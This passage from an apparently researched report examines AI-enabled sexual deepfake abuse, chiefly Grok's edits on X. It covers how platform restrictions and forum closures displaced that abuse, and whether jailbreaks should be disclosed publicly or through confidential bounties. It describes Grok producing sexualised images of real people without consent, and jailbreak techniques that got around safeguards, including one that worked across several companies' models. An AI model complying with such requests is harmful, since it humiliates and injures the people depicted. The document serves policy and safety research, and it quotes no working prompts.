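| 1 in 900 | 1.8 million | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 million | Eleven times |

All three fractions are guesses, and none is absurd, so the evidence is compatible with either much less or much more sexual content in private than in public.

Thorn's survey allows a rough estimate of the bias. Of the 24 people who admitted making deepfake nudes, only 7% said they had shared them with strangers, for example by posting them on a website. An outsider who found every such post would discover only about one maker in 14. If the same people had used a public reply bot, an outsider could in principle have found all of them. So a public tool could appear to have about 14 times as many abusers as a private one even if the real numbers were equal.

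That estimate rests on about two people, so by chance alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 50 times. The gap would be larger because outsiders won't find every post. But it would be smaller if some of the 29% of makers who had shared pictures with friends they knew only online did so in groups that researchers can join.

When outsiders count misuse, the bias almost certainly makes public surfaces look worse. A provider that counted misuse on both surfaces from its own records could avoid most of that bias, and would also see refused requests and posts that users had deleted. It would still need to search both surfaces equally hard. Victims complain about public posts, so a company that mainly follows up complaints will find a larger share of public misuse than of private misuse. No provider can count what people do with models on their own machines.

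The bias is harder to predict in estimates of how fast misuse spreads, because private misuse tends to become known in bursts, when a journalist finds a set of links or a company publishes a report. WIRED's findings in January and June could look like two separate surges on Grok's website, even if people had been making such images at a steady rate.

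## What happened when channels were restricted or closed

Companies and lawmakers have sometimes restricted or closed places where people misused AI. Researchers can treat such an event as a natural experiment, comparing what people did before and after a change that the researchers didn't arrange. The main difficulty is displacement, where people respond to a restriction by continuing the misuse elsewhere. If misuse falls in the place researchers are watching, some of it may have moved to places where nobody is counting it.

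### X's restrictions on Grok

X restricted Grok's image making twice within a week. On 8 January 2026, Grok posted that it would make and edit pictures only for paying subscribers, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok under fire over sexualized images despite new limits* (2026). Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the feature had been free with daily limits, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the vast majority of users lost access. On 14 January, X announced that it had also stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The statement, quoted in Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026), added that X was blocking all users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal.

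According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of Grok's public images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If these users kept making images at the same rate and few other people subscribed, the paywall cut the total by about 78%. That alone would have changed the share of images that were sexualised only if subscribers wanted different images from everyone else.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from 53% in late December to under 10% on 13 and 14 January. For the 53% figure, Bouchaud had one of Google's Gemini models label 20,000 images, then checked 100 by hand. AI Forensics doesn't give the size of the January sample. Even if it contained only 100 images, a result below 10% would be very unlikely if the true share were 20%.

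Both figures measure how revealing the pictures were, not how abusive they were. They include pictures of invented people and of people who asked for pictures of themselves. They leave out other harmful edits, such as removing a Muslim woman's hijab, which AI Forensics also regards as image abuse.

Together, the two changes imply that Grok posted about 96% fewer images of people in minimal attire after the paywall, assuming that subscribers made as many pictures as before. Of every 100 images it posted before the paywall, 53 showed someone in minimal attire. Afterwards, it would have posted about 22 images for every 100 before, and at most two of those 22 would show someone in minimal attire.

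It is less clear which measure caused the fall in the share. AI Forensics took its second reading on the day before X announced the block and the day of the announcement, but X may have switched it on earlier. Subscribers may have been more careful because X has their payment details. The trend may have been fading anyway, or users may have grown nervous after Musk warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend following the paywall. Without a comparable platform that had no restrictions, researchers can't tell how much each of these contributed.

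Grok's replies stayed public throughout, so X didn't reduce the abuse by hiding the exchanges from other users. Restricted access and stronger safeguards are the most likely main causes of the decline, and X could presumably have introduced both in December without making Grok any less public.

The block also had gaps. On 15 January, Matthews (2026) reported in the Washington Times that free users could still change pictures on X through a separate editing tool, and staff at The Verge made sexualised edits. Reuters reporters tested Grok's chatbot with photos of themselves and their colleagues, whom they described as not having consented. It produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, while Grok's public account no longer produced as many. The drop in the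 chatbot's rate could be due to chance.

Users who only wanted a picture could move to Grok's separate app, which still made them without a subscription. Those who wanted to humiliate a woman under her own photo would have had to save the picture from the app and post it themselves. xAI could check from its own records whether abusive requests in the app rose on 9 January by about as much as they fell on X. If they did, most of the abuse moved to the app. If they hardly rose, most users had cared about the audience or the convenience.

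### The abuse that remained in February and March

Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still produced sexualised pictures of real people a month later. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they loaded the page listing Grok's latest replies at random times of day and collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for and received a sexualised picture of a real person. One researcher reviewed each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 requests in which users wrote as if they were the person in the photo lowers the share to 2.94%.

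The range from 2.94% to 3.05% depends only on those 57 cases and is not a margin of error. Human judgement affects the result much more. The reviewer rejected 42% of the conversations that the AI model had flagged, and accepting them all would have raised the figure to 5.3%. When three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

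Abuse continued throughout the five weeks. Its daily share was usually in the low single digits and once rose slightly above 6%, so no single day accounts for the overall figure.

Image making seems to have become much less common. Bouchaud estimated that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image. In the later sample, Grok made an image in 2.5% of conversations. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts requests and the second counts images. But part of the difference probably arose because Grok turned away free users and others stopped asking.

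Some users may also have responded to X's block by changing what they asked for on the same surface. The block specifically mentioned bikinis, and "bikini" was among the most prominent words in image requests in late December. In February and March, only 5% of the abusive conversations involved a request for swimwear, while 60% involved some other or more general request to make clothing more revealing. Nobody has sorted the December requests into the same categories, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

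The 3% figure measures something different from the 65% that the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported for the peak, so the two don't show that abuse fell by a factor of more than 20.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 65% of images | About 3% of conversations with an image |
| Dates | 29 December to 8 January | 19 February to 27 March |
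| Sample | 20,000 random images | 50,041 conversations with pictures still online |
| What counted | A realistic picture of anyone in a sexual pose, underwear or swimwear | A request to sexualise a real person, with which Grok complied |
| Who decided | An AI tool | An AI model, then a person |

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center ignored the wording of requests. An image of an invented woman on a beach would therefore count towards the 65% but not towards the 3%. Suppose that, of the 65 in every 100 images counted at the peak, 40 were abusive by the stricter definition and the other 25 showed invented people or users who had asked for pictures of themselves. The abusive share would then have fallen from 40% to 3%, a factor of about 13. If only ten were abusive, it would have fallen by a factor of about three.

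Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell, because all their data come from after the restrictions. The two AI Forensics measurements are better evidence of a change, since the group apparently used the same definition both times.

The later sample better shows who continued. The 839 abusive users made up about 4% of everyone who asked for an image, and the 170 repeat requesters among them (20.3%) accounted for 56.2% of the cases. If X had banned every user after their first case, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%, as long as nobody came back with a new account. The benefit could be larger, because the researchers collected only some of Grok's conversations and will have missed other requests from some users who appear once in the sample.

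### The Take It Down Act and the closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025. Its operators said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. A week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate pictures of people without their consent, including pictures made with AI. The act became law on 19 May. The provider may have been reacting to it, but nobody has confirmed this.

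Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on 4chan and two other forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They treated the vote and the closure as one intervention because the two came too close together to study separately.

Activity on these forums was already changing, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro instead used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the intervention. Each forum has many sections for other kinds of pornography, which the law and the closure shouldn't have affected much. The method weights these sections so that their average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the intervention. The same weighted average after the intervention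 is then the estimate for the deepfake section.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deepfake section got 170 posts a week before the intervention, while two ordinary sections got 100 and 200. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 reproduce the 170:

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 200 = 170

If the ordinary sections then grow to 110 and 220 posts, the prediction for the deepfake section is:

0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 220 = 187

If it actually gets 250 posts, the estimated effect is 63 posts a week. The real calculation uses more sections and matches their week-by-week history instead of a single number.

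To see whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the procedure for each ordinary section, as if the intervention had targeted it. They then ranked all the sections by how far each strayed from its prediction after the intervention, relative to how far it had strayed before. On Website A, the deepfake section ranked first out of 27, which would happen by chance one time in 27, or 3.7% of the time.

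| Forum and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
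| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The extra posts came to about half of the section's weekly average on Website A, a third on 4chan and a little over a tenth on Website B. The 4chan result is the least certain statistically. With only ten boards to compare, even ranking first would happen by chance 10% of the time. An incident had also taken 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, and activity was still recovering in May.

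Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity between platforms. They have good evidence that sexual deepfakes didn't decline on these forums. Their evidence that people moved there from MrDeepFakes is much weaker, because they didn't track individual users.

Many of Website A's new contributors seem to have come from somewhere other than MrDeepFakes. Website A gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than predicted for 23 weeks, or nearly 2,600 in total. MrDeepFakes had only 1,880 contributors in the count that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro use for comparison, so even if all of them had moved to Website A, they wouldn't fully explain the increase. Some people may appear in the total twice, since the researchers counted anyone who posted again after a two-month break as newly active. Others may have only watched videos on MrDeepFakes and started posting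 after it closed, but some had probably never used it.

The kinds of pictures don't all fit displacement from MrDeepFakes either. That site was best known for celebrity deepfakes, and Website A's section would have been a natural replacement because it allows only pictures of people with some public profile. On 4chan, however, most requests seemed to be for pictures of private individuals. On Website B, posts tagged as fakes or celebrities didn't rise significantly, although users may have changed how they tagged their posts.

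Better AI tools could explain much of the increase. The synthetic control is built from sections that aren't devoted to AI pictures, so it can't account for anything that affects AI pornography alone, such as the release of a better image generator. Posting on Website A began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to a 16 March deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of the intervention to that date and found a similar gap of 763 posts a week. This strengthens the evidence that posting rose, but a new AI tool released in March would have produced the same result.

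The study also provides little evidence about enforcement, because its data end in September 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the three forums were taking pictures down in response to the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. Platforms have to remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims can report platforms that don't, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

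That duty may make more difference on X than on specialist forums. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which researchers reported images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those reported for breach of copyright. Even 48 hours can be too slow, as the fake Taylor Swift pictures showed. The duty also offers little protection against pictures that people make and keep in private, because the women in them may never find out.

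### Reddit's jailbreak forum

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, its main forum for getting around ChatGPT's safeguards, in December 2025. PiunikaWeb reported that the forum had more than 229,000 users and that Reddit closed it without warning. The notice on the closed page cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit.

PiunikaWeb also wrote that former members were filling Discord servers, but it gave no figures or source. The article appeared within hours of the ban, too soon to measure how many people had moved or whether they misused ChatGPT less. Outsiders could later have counted new jailbreaks on other forums, but only OpenAI could have checked whether fewer people tried them.

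Discord servers could be busy even if most members hadn't moved there. Most of the 229,000 members probably only read posts, since Shen and colleagues found just 803 accounts sharing jailbreaks in 2023. If 1,000 active members moved to Discord and the rest lost interest, the servers would seem busy and new jailbreaks might appear as often as before, even though more than 99% of the audience had left.

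The timing of Reddit's ban makes its effects harder to study. X changed its terms of service to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, and restricted Grok in the same weeks. If public discussion of jailbreaks declined that winter, the ban would be only one of several possible reasons.

### Casual and committed users

Studies of earlier bans have had mixed results, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's review. Some found less activity and less hostility on the platform that imposed the ban, while others found that people regrouped elsewhere, often in less visible places. These findings can be compatible, since a platform may improve because its worst users have left.

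The review's closest precedent for the Take It Down Act is a pair of US laws against sex trafficking. In 2018, two large websites for sex advertisements stopped operating two weeks after Congress passed the laws. Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022) found that advertisements and visits to offshore sites increased significantly within months, with no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women.

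Displacement is probably greatest among committed users. People who post on a specialist forum have already sought one out, and many will know of others. Someone who asked Grok for a bikini edit because he saw a stranger do it may never have heard of a nudify app. After the paywall, he would have had to subscribe, switch to Grok's app or find another tool, and he may not have cared enough to do any of these. This would explain why abuse fell so sharply on X but not on the three forums. This is a guess, because nobody outside xAI knows what the users who lost access did next.

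The measured effect of a restriction also depends on whether researchers count people or pictures. In the February and March sample, 669 of the 839 abusive users, or 80%, appeared only once, and they accounted for 44% of the cases. If a new restriction stopped all of these users while every repeat user moved to another tool, the number of abusers would fall by 80% but the number of abusive pictures by only 44%. Casual users probably made up a larger share in early January, before the paywall, so the restrictions may have prevented a larger share of the pictures then.

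The paywall separated the two groups crudely. It kept out anyone unwilling to pay, including people with harmless requests, and let in any committed abuser with a subscription. X also pays subscribers for attracting attention, so those with a financial reason to post shocking pictures kept their access until the block of 14 January.

Even when a closure reduces misuse, the reduction may not last. MrDeepFakes launched in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its forum for deepfakes, and stayed open for seven years, becoming one of the largest websites of its kind. A researcher who compared the two in the month of the ban might have concluded that it had worked, because a large forum had gone and only a new website had replaced it.

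## Studies of disclosure, from software flaws to jailbreaks

Restrictions usually come after misuse has spread. Someone who discovers a flaw before then, when few others know about it, has to decide whom to tell. Computer security researchers have argued about that decision for decades and have measured some of its consequences. There seems to be no comparable study of jailbreaks, so this section relies on the software results, which apply to jailbreaks only partly.

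### Telling everyone, the vendor or nobody

In full disclosure, the finder publishes a flaw as soon as they find it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor and gives it time to prepare a patch before the flaw is published. In non-disclosure, the flaw never becomes public, because the finder keeps it secret or the vendor fixes it quietly.

In an article for LSE Business Review, information systems researchers Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra explain why nobody can simply warn defenders about a software flaw and keep it secret from attackers. It is often unclear who is a defender and who is an attacker, and secrets leak. Fixes take time to reach every affected system, and some attackers may already have found the flaw themselves.

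When a misuse technique appears in a public AI thread, the result is close to full disclosure, because the provider, possible imitators and possible victims can all see it at once. A technique shared only in a closed group is a bad case of non-disclosure, because only the people misusing it know about it. Private chats that the provider monitors are a little like coordinated disclosure, because the provider can learn of a technique before the public does. Unlike in coordinated disclosure, though, no outsider is waiting to publish the technique if the provider does nothing.

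### Faster patches and more attacks

Public disclosure seems to make vendors patch flaws faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) combined records from the security website SecurityFocus and from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance per day of patching a secret flaw, disclosure would shorten the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

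In the earlier worked example, one technique spread in public and another in private. The provider patched the public technique on day 10 and never found the private one. If this ratio had held, the provider would have patched the private technique on day 25, two and a half times as late as the public one. The private technique would then have reached about 4,800 people, compared with 22,900 for the public one, and each would have produced roughly 50,000 uses. So publicity that speeds up patches only this much would leave more people misusing the system, without reducing the amount of misuse.

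The ratio may understate how much publicity helps with AI, though. An AI provider may never have heard of a technique that people use only in private, whereas a software vendor that is slow to patch a secret flaw already knows about the flaw.

Publicity also brings more attacks. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that isn't public yet. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) describe a study they had published the year before, which used data that the antivirus company Symantec collected from 11 million computers. They identified malicious files that exploited flaws that were public by then, and searched download records going back to February 2008 to see when each file first appeared. If a file appeared before its flaw was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack.

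The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of them not previously known as zero-days. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaws were disclosed. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Of the other flaws from those years that attackers went on to exploit, they attacked 42% within 30 days of disclosure.

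The 100,000-fold increase is the most extreme value, and it counts different malicious files rather than computers attacked. Attackers can repackage one program as many files, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains the whole increase. The counts from before disclosure may also be too low, because the method only picks up files that Symantec's software later detected and misses any program that attackers had abandoned by then. The counts also don't measure damage, and a few quiet attacks on well-chosen targets may do more damage than thousands of crude ones.

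Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure of flaws with what they call limited disclosure, which is much the same as coordinated disclosure. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. With full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. But they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

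Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure also speeds up countermeasures, because attackers give up on a flaw once it stops working. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. AI providers may be similarly overworked in the weeks after they release a new model.

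The same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm, depending on how many firms are unprotected when they arrive. Of 1,000 attacks, about 600 can succeed if 60% of firms are unprotected, but only about 200 if 20% are. Full disclosure makes both attacks and protection come sooner, and a count of alerts can't show which shifts more. The people who found the flaws also chose how to disclose them, and those who published immediately may have found different kinds of flaws.

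Attacks rose enormously when Bilge and Dumitras compared the same flaws before and after disclosure, but stayed level when Mitra and Ransbotham compared two routes by which flaws become public. Both results can be true, because a flaw could attract 1,000 times as many attacks once it is known, whichever route it took. Neither study shows what would have happened if the flaws had stayed secret for good, which is the closest equivalent to a technique that never leaves private chats.

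### How jailbreaks differ

The table compares a typical software flaw with a jailbreak. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and a downloaded one runs on the user's own.

| | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed to reuse it | Often considerable, unless someone shares a ready-made program | Copying text | Copying text, once the model is running |
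| Does a patch close it? | Usually | Often only partly | Not in copies people already have |
| Who has to act? | The vendor, then often every user | The provider | Every user, including those misusing it |
| Do small changes get round a patch? | Usually not | Often | There is usually no patch to get round |
| Are other companies' products affected? | Mainly if they share code | Sometimes | Sometimes |

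Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps attackers most when they couldn't have found the knowledge themselves but can use it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The zone is narrow for a complicated software flaw, because many of the people who could exploit it could also have discovered it. Most people fall in the zone for a jailbreak that works when pasted into a chat window, because they couldn't write one but can paste it.

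Publication helps defenders most when there is a good fix that reaches everyone cheaply. Software vendors can often write a fix within weeks, and it usually removes the flaw completely. Before chatbot jailbreaks appeared, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partly, and can be expensive or make the system work less well. The jailbreaks of 2023 support this warning, since changing a tenth of the words revived many that OpenAI's update had blocked.

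CSET also thought that attacks on machine-learning systems were too brittle to be of much practical use. That didn't fit the jailbreaks of 2023 well, but it fits those that Gasmi and colleagues tested in 2025 much better, because they rarely worked. Publishing a technique that has mostly stopped working does little harm, and defenders learn little from it.

A provider can patch a hosted model for everyone at once. This weakens a standard argument for full disclosure, that users need to know about a flaw to protect themselves. When someone uses Grok to undress a woman in a photo, the user is the attacker, and the woman has no patch to install. Knowing about the flaw may help her complain or get a picture removed, but only the provider can fix the flaw.

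Publishing a jailbreak for a downloaded model can't lead to a fix for existing copies. Some locks are also hard to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings. There was no simple remedy short of replacing the systems, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing a jailbreak for a downloaded model may not help attackers much, however, since they can often remove the model's safeguards anyway.

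Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than it helped in a significant share of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws. Their main reason was that AI is often used to exploit social habits. For example, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no company can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. This argument applies less to a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the provider can at least partly block it.

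Some techniques also work on several companies' models. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that researchers at Mindgard, an AI security company, got prohibited images from Grok with a technique that had already worked on ChatGPT. Publishing such a technique once the first company has patched it exposes the others, but waiting for all of them to patch it may take a long time. Grok's developer didn't respond to Axios, and according to Mindgard the jailbreak was still working.

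### Reporting channels and bounty terms

Some people may publish jailbreaks because they don't know where to report them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers hadn't heard of the existing channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion partly explains why so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

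Researchers found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors or publish them, even when several models could have the same flaw. Someone who finds a technique that works on five companies' models may therefore have to fill in five different forms. Recipients of these reports said it was critical to know whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT's form and one of Google's included a question about this.

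In response, Longpre and colleagues built a free reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI. A reporter answers as few as six questions and can then send the same report to several developers, flaw databases and government agencies. If the flaw involves sexual images of children, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found. It is not yet known whether the tool leads to more reports or faster patches, and its designers acknowledge that collecting details of unpatched flaws in one place could attract attackers.

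Companies also pay for jailbreaks through bounty programmes, usually on condition that the finder keeps them secret. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the programme's test questions about biological dangers. Its non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

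In 2026, OpenAI opened reporting of some AI flaws to the public but kept jailbreak reporting private. In March, it launched a public bounty for safety problems such as attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, while leaving jailbreaks to private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). In July, it made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Anthropic has also opened a programme for jailbreaks of its model Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks, and proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity. Companies and governments that adopted such a scale could discuss how dangerous a jailbreak is without sharing its text.

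Confidential bounties resemble coordinated disclosure without a publication date. In coordinated disclosure, the vendor knows the flaw will be published, often after about a month, so it has a reason to hurry. Someone who has signed a permanent non-disclosure agreement can't apply that pressure. A company that pays $50,000 for a jailbreak presumably wants to fix it, but outsiders can't check whether it did, or how long it took. The person who found the jailbreak also can't warn another company whose model has the same weakness unless the first company agrees.

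British officials have left open how public these programmes should be. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute broadly welcomed the bounties. They warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and asked whether companies could cooperate on attacks that work on more than one model. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) says the newest standards emphasise continuous disclosure of flaws after launch. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes and would benefit from this emphasis.

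### Defence research and working copies

Much of the research on defences depends on published jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues could train and test their detector only because people had posted hundreds of jailbreaks where researchers could collect them. If people had instead reported them all to confidential bounty programmes, each company might have built a good detector for its own models, but universities and smaller developers would have had few jailbreaks to study. The public would also have known less about how easily the safeguards failed.

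The same collections also supplied jailbreaks to anyone who wanted to misuse ChatGPT. Giving people the full text of a successful attack can help some of them fix the flaw and others reuse the attack, as happened in Tensor Trust. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for a real AI product. The answer probably depends on how many would-be abusers already had the technique, how well the provider can block it, and whether the provider would have acted without pressure.

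Shevlane and Dafoe reject an argument often made for publication, that an individual may as well go ahead because someone else would soon publish the same thing. They point out that if everyone reasons that way, everyone publishes, even when all would prefer a general rule against it. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. That is a fair answer where a field can agree on a rule, as academic researchers might. It is less persuasive for jailbreaks, because many of the people who find them belong to no field and post them for fun.

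### What news coverage adds

Providers seem to respond more to news coverage than to a jailbreak simply being available online. Microsoft strengthened its image generator's safeguards after the Taylor Swift scandal, and Grok began to refuse undressing requests after the coverage of May 2025, whereas one ChatGPT jailbreak still worked after more than 240 days online. Three examples are weak evidence, though, and the companies may already have been working on changes. Coverage also doesn't guarantee a quick response, since X was slow to act during the New Year surge.

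Still, if attention gets companies to act, journalists can draw it without publishing a prompt's wording. Axios reviewed Mindgard's prompt and described the pictures it produced, but didn't publish the prompt. Its reporters also tried the prompt, and Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard said the prompt could work after several attempts. Reporting the refusals gave readers a more accurate idea of the risk than the researchers' demonstration alone would have.

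This approach works only when people can describe a technique without revealing how to use it. Anyone who reads that Grok will undress a woman in a photo when asked knows enough to try it. Reporters who wanted to persuade xAI to act could hardly have exposed the abuse on X without telling more people how to commit it. They could still avoid repeating the most effective requests or showing the results, much as suicide-reporting guidelines ask journalists to leave out the method.

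### Withholding part of the information

Of the compromises between full disclosure and secrecy, only delayed publication has much evidence on actual attacks. That evidence comes from Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison, which covers software.

OpenAI borrowed the idea in February 2019, when it held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding GPT-2 back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, when software researchers often wait about one month.

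The replication proved that capable outsiders could build such a model. The delay may still have prevented some misuse, because many would-be abusers had less skill or computing power than the students. Once the students published their version, those people no longer needed either. Without records of how many people misused the two models, no one can say how much harm the delay prevented.

A company can also delay a product's release instead of delaying disclosure of its flaws. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in safeguards that weren't yet in public use. Anthropic could then fix the safeguards before ordinary users could copy any technique the researchers found. This works only for techniques that a limited group of testers finds.

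Other middle courses are common but largely untested:

- Researchers can publish only totals. The estimate of three million sexualised images on Grok conveyed the scale of the abuse without quoting a single request. The public feed in Tensor Trust also left out the text of attacks, but since every player saw the same feed, the data can't show whether this reduced attacks.
- They can leave abusive sites unnamed, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did, although this makes the results harder for others to check. It may not keep determined people away for long, since many of the makers of deepfake nudes in Thorn's survey had found their tool with a search engine.
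- They can describe a technique without giving its text. Chen and colleagues propose this for security tools that show people the attacks made against them, but as a hypothesis for others to test.

The last of these would be fairly easy to test. An experimenter could run a game like Tensor Trust and randomly show some players the full text of each attack on them and others only a description. If players with the description repaired their defences just as well but reused fewer attacks, companies would have a good reason to describe attacks in their reports rather than quote them. But the description might be too vague to help with repairs, or clear enough for an experienced attacker to reconstruct the text.

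## Choosing how visible AI interactions should be

Before anyone has a flaw to disclose, the company that runs an AI system decides who can see requests and outputs. It can make some parts public and keep others private. For example, it could publish answers but hide the requests, or let people ask questions in public but edit photos only in private.

### The case for visibility

Public abuse leaves evidence that outsiders can use. Fontana and colleagues could count Grok's abusive pictures using only ten X accounts, because the page that listed its replies was open to any user. The musician in Rio de Janeiro found out about the pictures of her through her notifications. Regulators could also act quickly. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026).

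The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) points out that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm harder for parents to see and regulators to find.

Public answers also have legitimate uses. When someone asks Grok in a thread whether a claim is true, everyone reading the thread can see the reply. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), whose work Fontana and colleagues summarise, analysed 1.6 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI system that people can call on in X threads. The two systems largely agreed with each other and with Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write. Caramancion (2026) found fewer personal attacks around corrections involving Grok than around corrections directly from people.

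The benefit to readers may be small, though, because hardly anyone sees a typical Grok reply.

A company could keep most of these benefits without publishing images. Grok made an image in only 2.5% of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected. If X had moved all image generation to a private window, the other 97.5% of conversations could have stayed public.

### The case for privacy

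When AI interactions are private, bystanders don't see misuse they could copy, and an abuser who wants an audience gains less from the tool. Privacy also spares the target some humiliation. When Grok posts a sexualised picture under a woman's own photo, her relatives and colleagues may see it before she does. About 23% of the targets in the sample from February and March 2026 were private individuals, who are less likely than celebrities to have a lawyer or a large following to defend them.

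A woman can't complain about a picture made in private while she doesn't know it exists. According to Ofcom, creating a non-consensual intimate image, or asking for one to be created, became unlawful under British law on 6 February 2026. Sharing one was already illegal.

Privacy matters most to the many users who don't misuse AI. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and they would ask less frankly if strangers could read their chats. Making ordinary chats public would do these users a lot of harm to catch a small number of abusers. The practical question is how to handle particular features, such as image editing inside a social network.

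### Seven options for an operator

| Option | What it changes | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private by default | Bystanders see neither the request nor the output | Outsiders can't count abuse, and targets may never learn of it | Moderate but indirect, from theory and experiments on copying |
| Public output, hidden request | Bystanders see what is possible but not the wording | Readers can't judge an answer without the question | Weak |
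| Checks before posting | Fewer abusive pictures appear | The check blocks some harmless pictures | Fairly strong, though from cases without a control group |
| Limits on near-identical requests | A trend slows once it has started | Popular harmless requests may be blocked too | Weak |
| Delays or limits on new features | Fewer people can exploit a weakness before the company finds it | Harmless users wait, and the company earns less | Weak |
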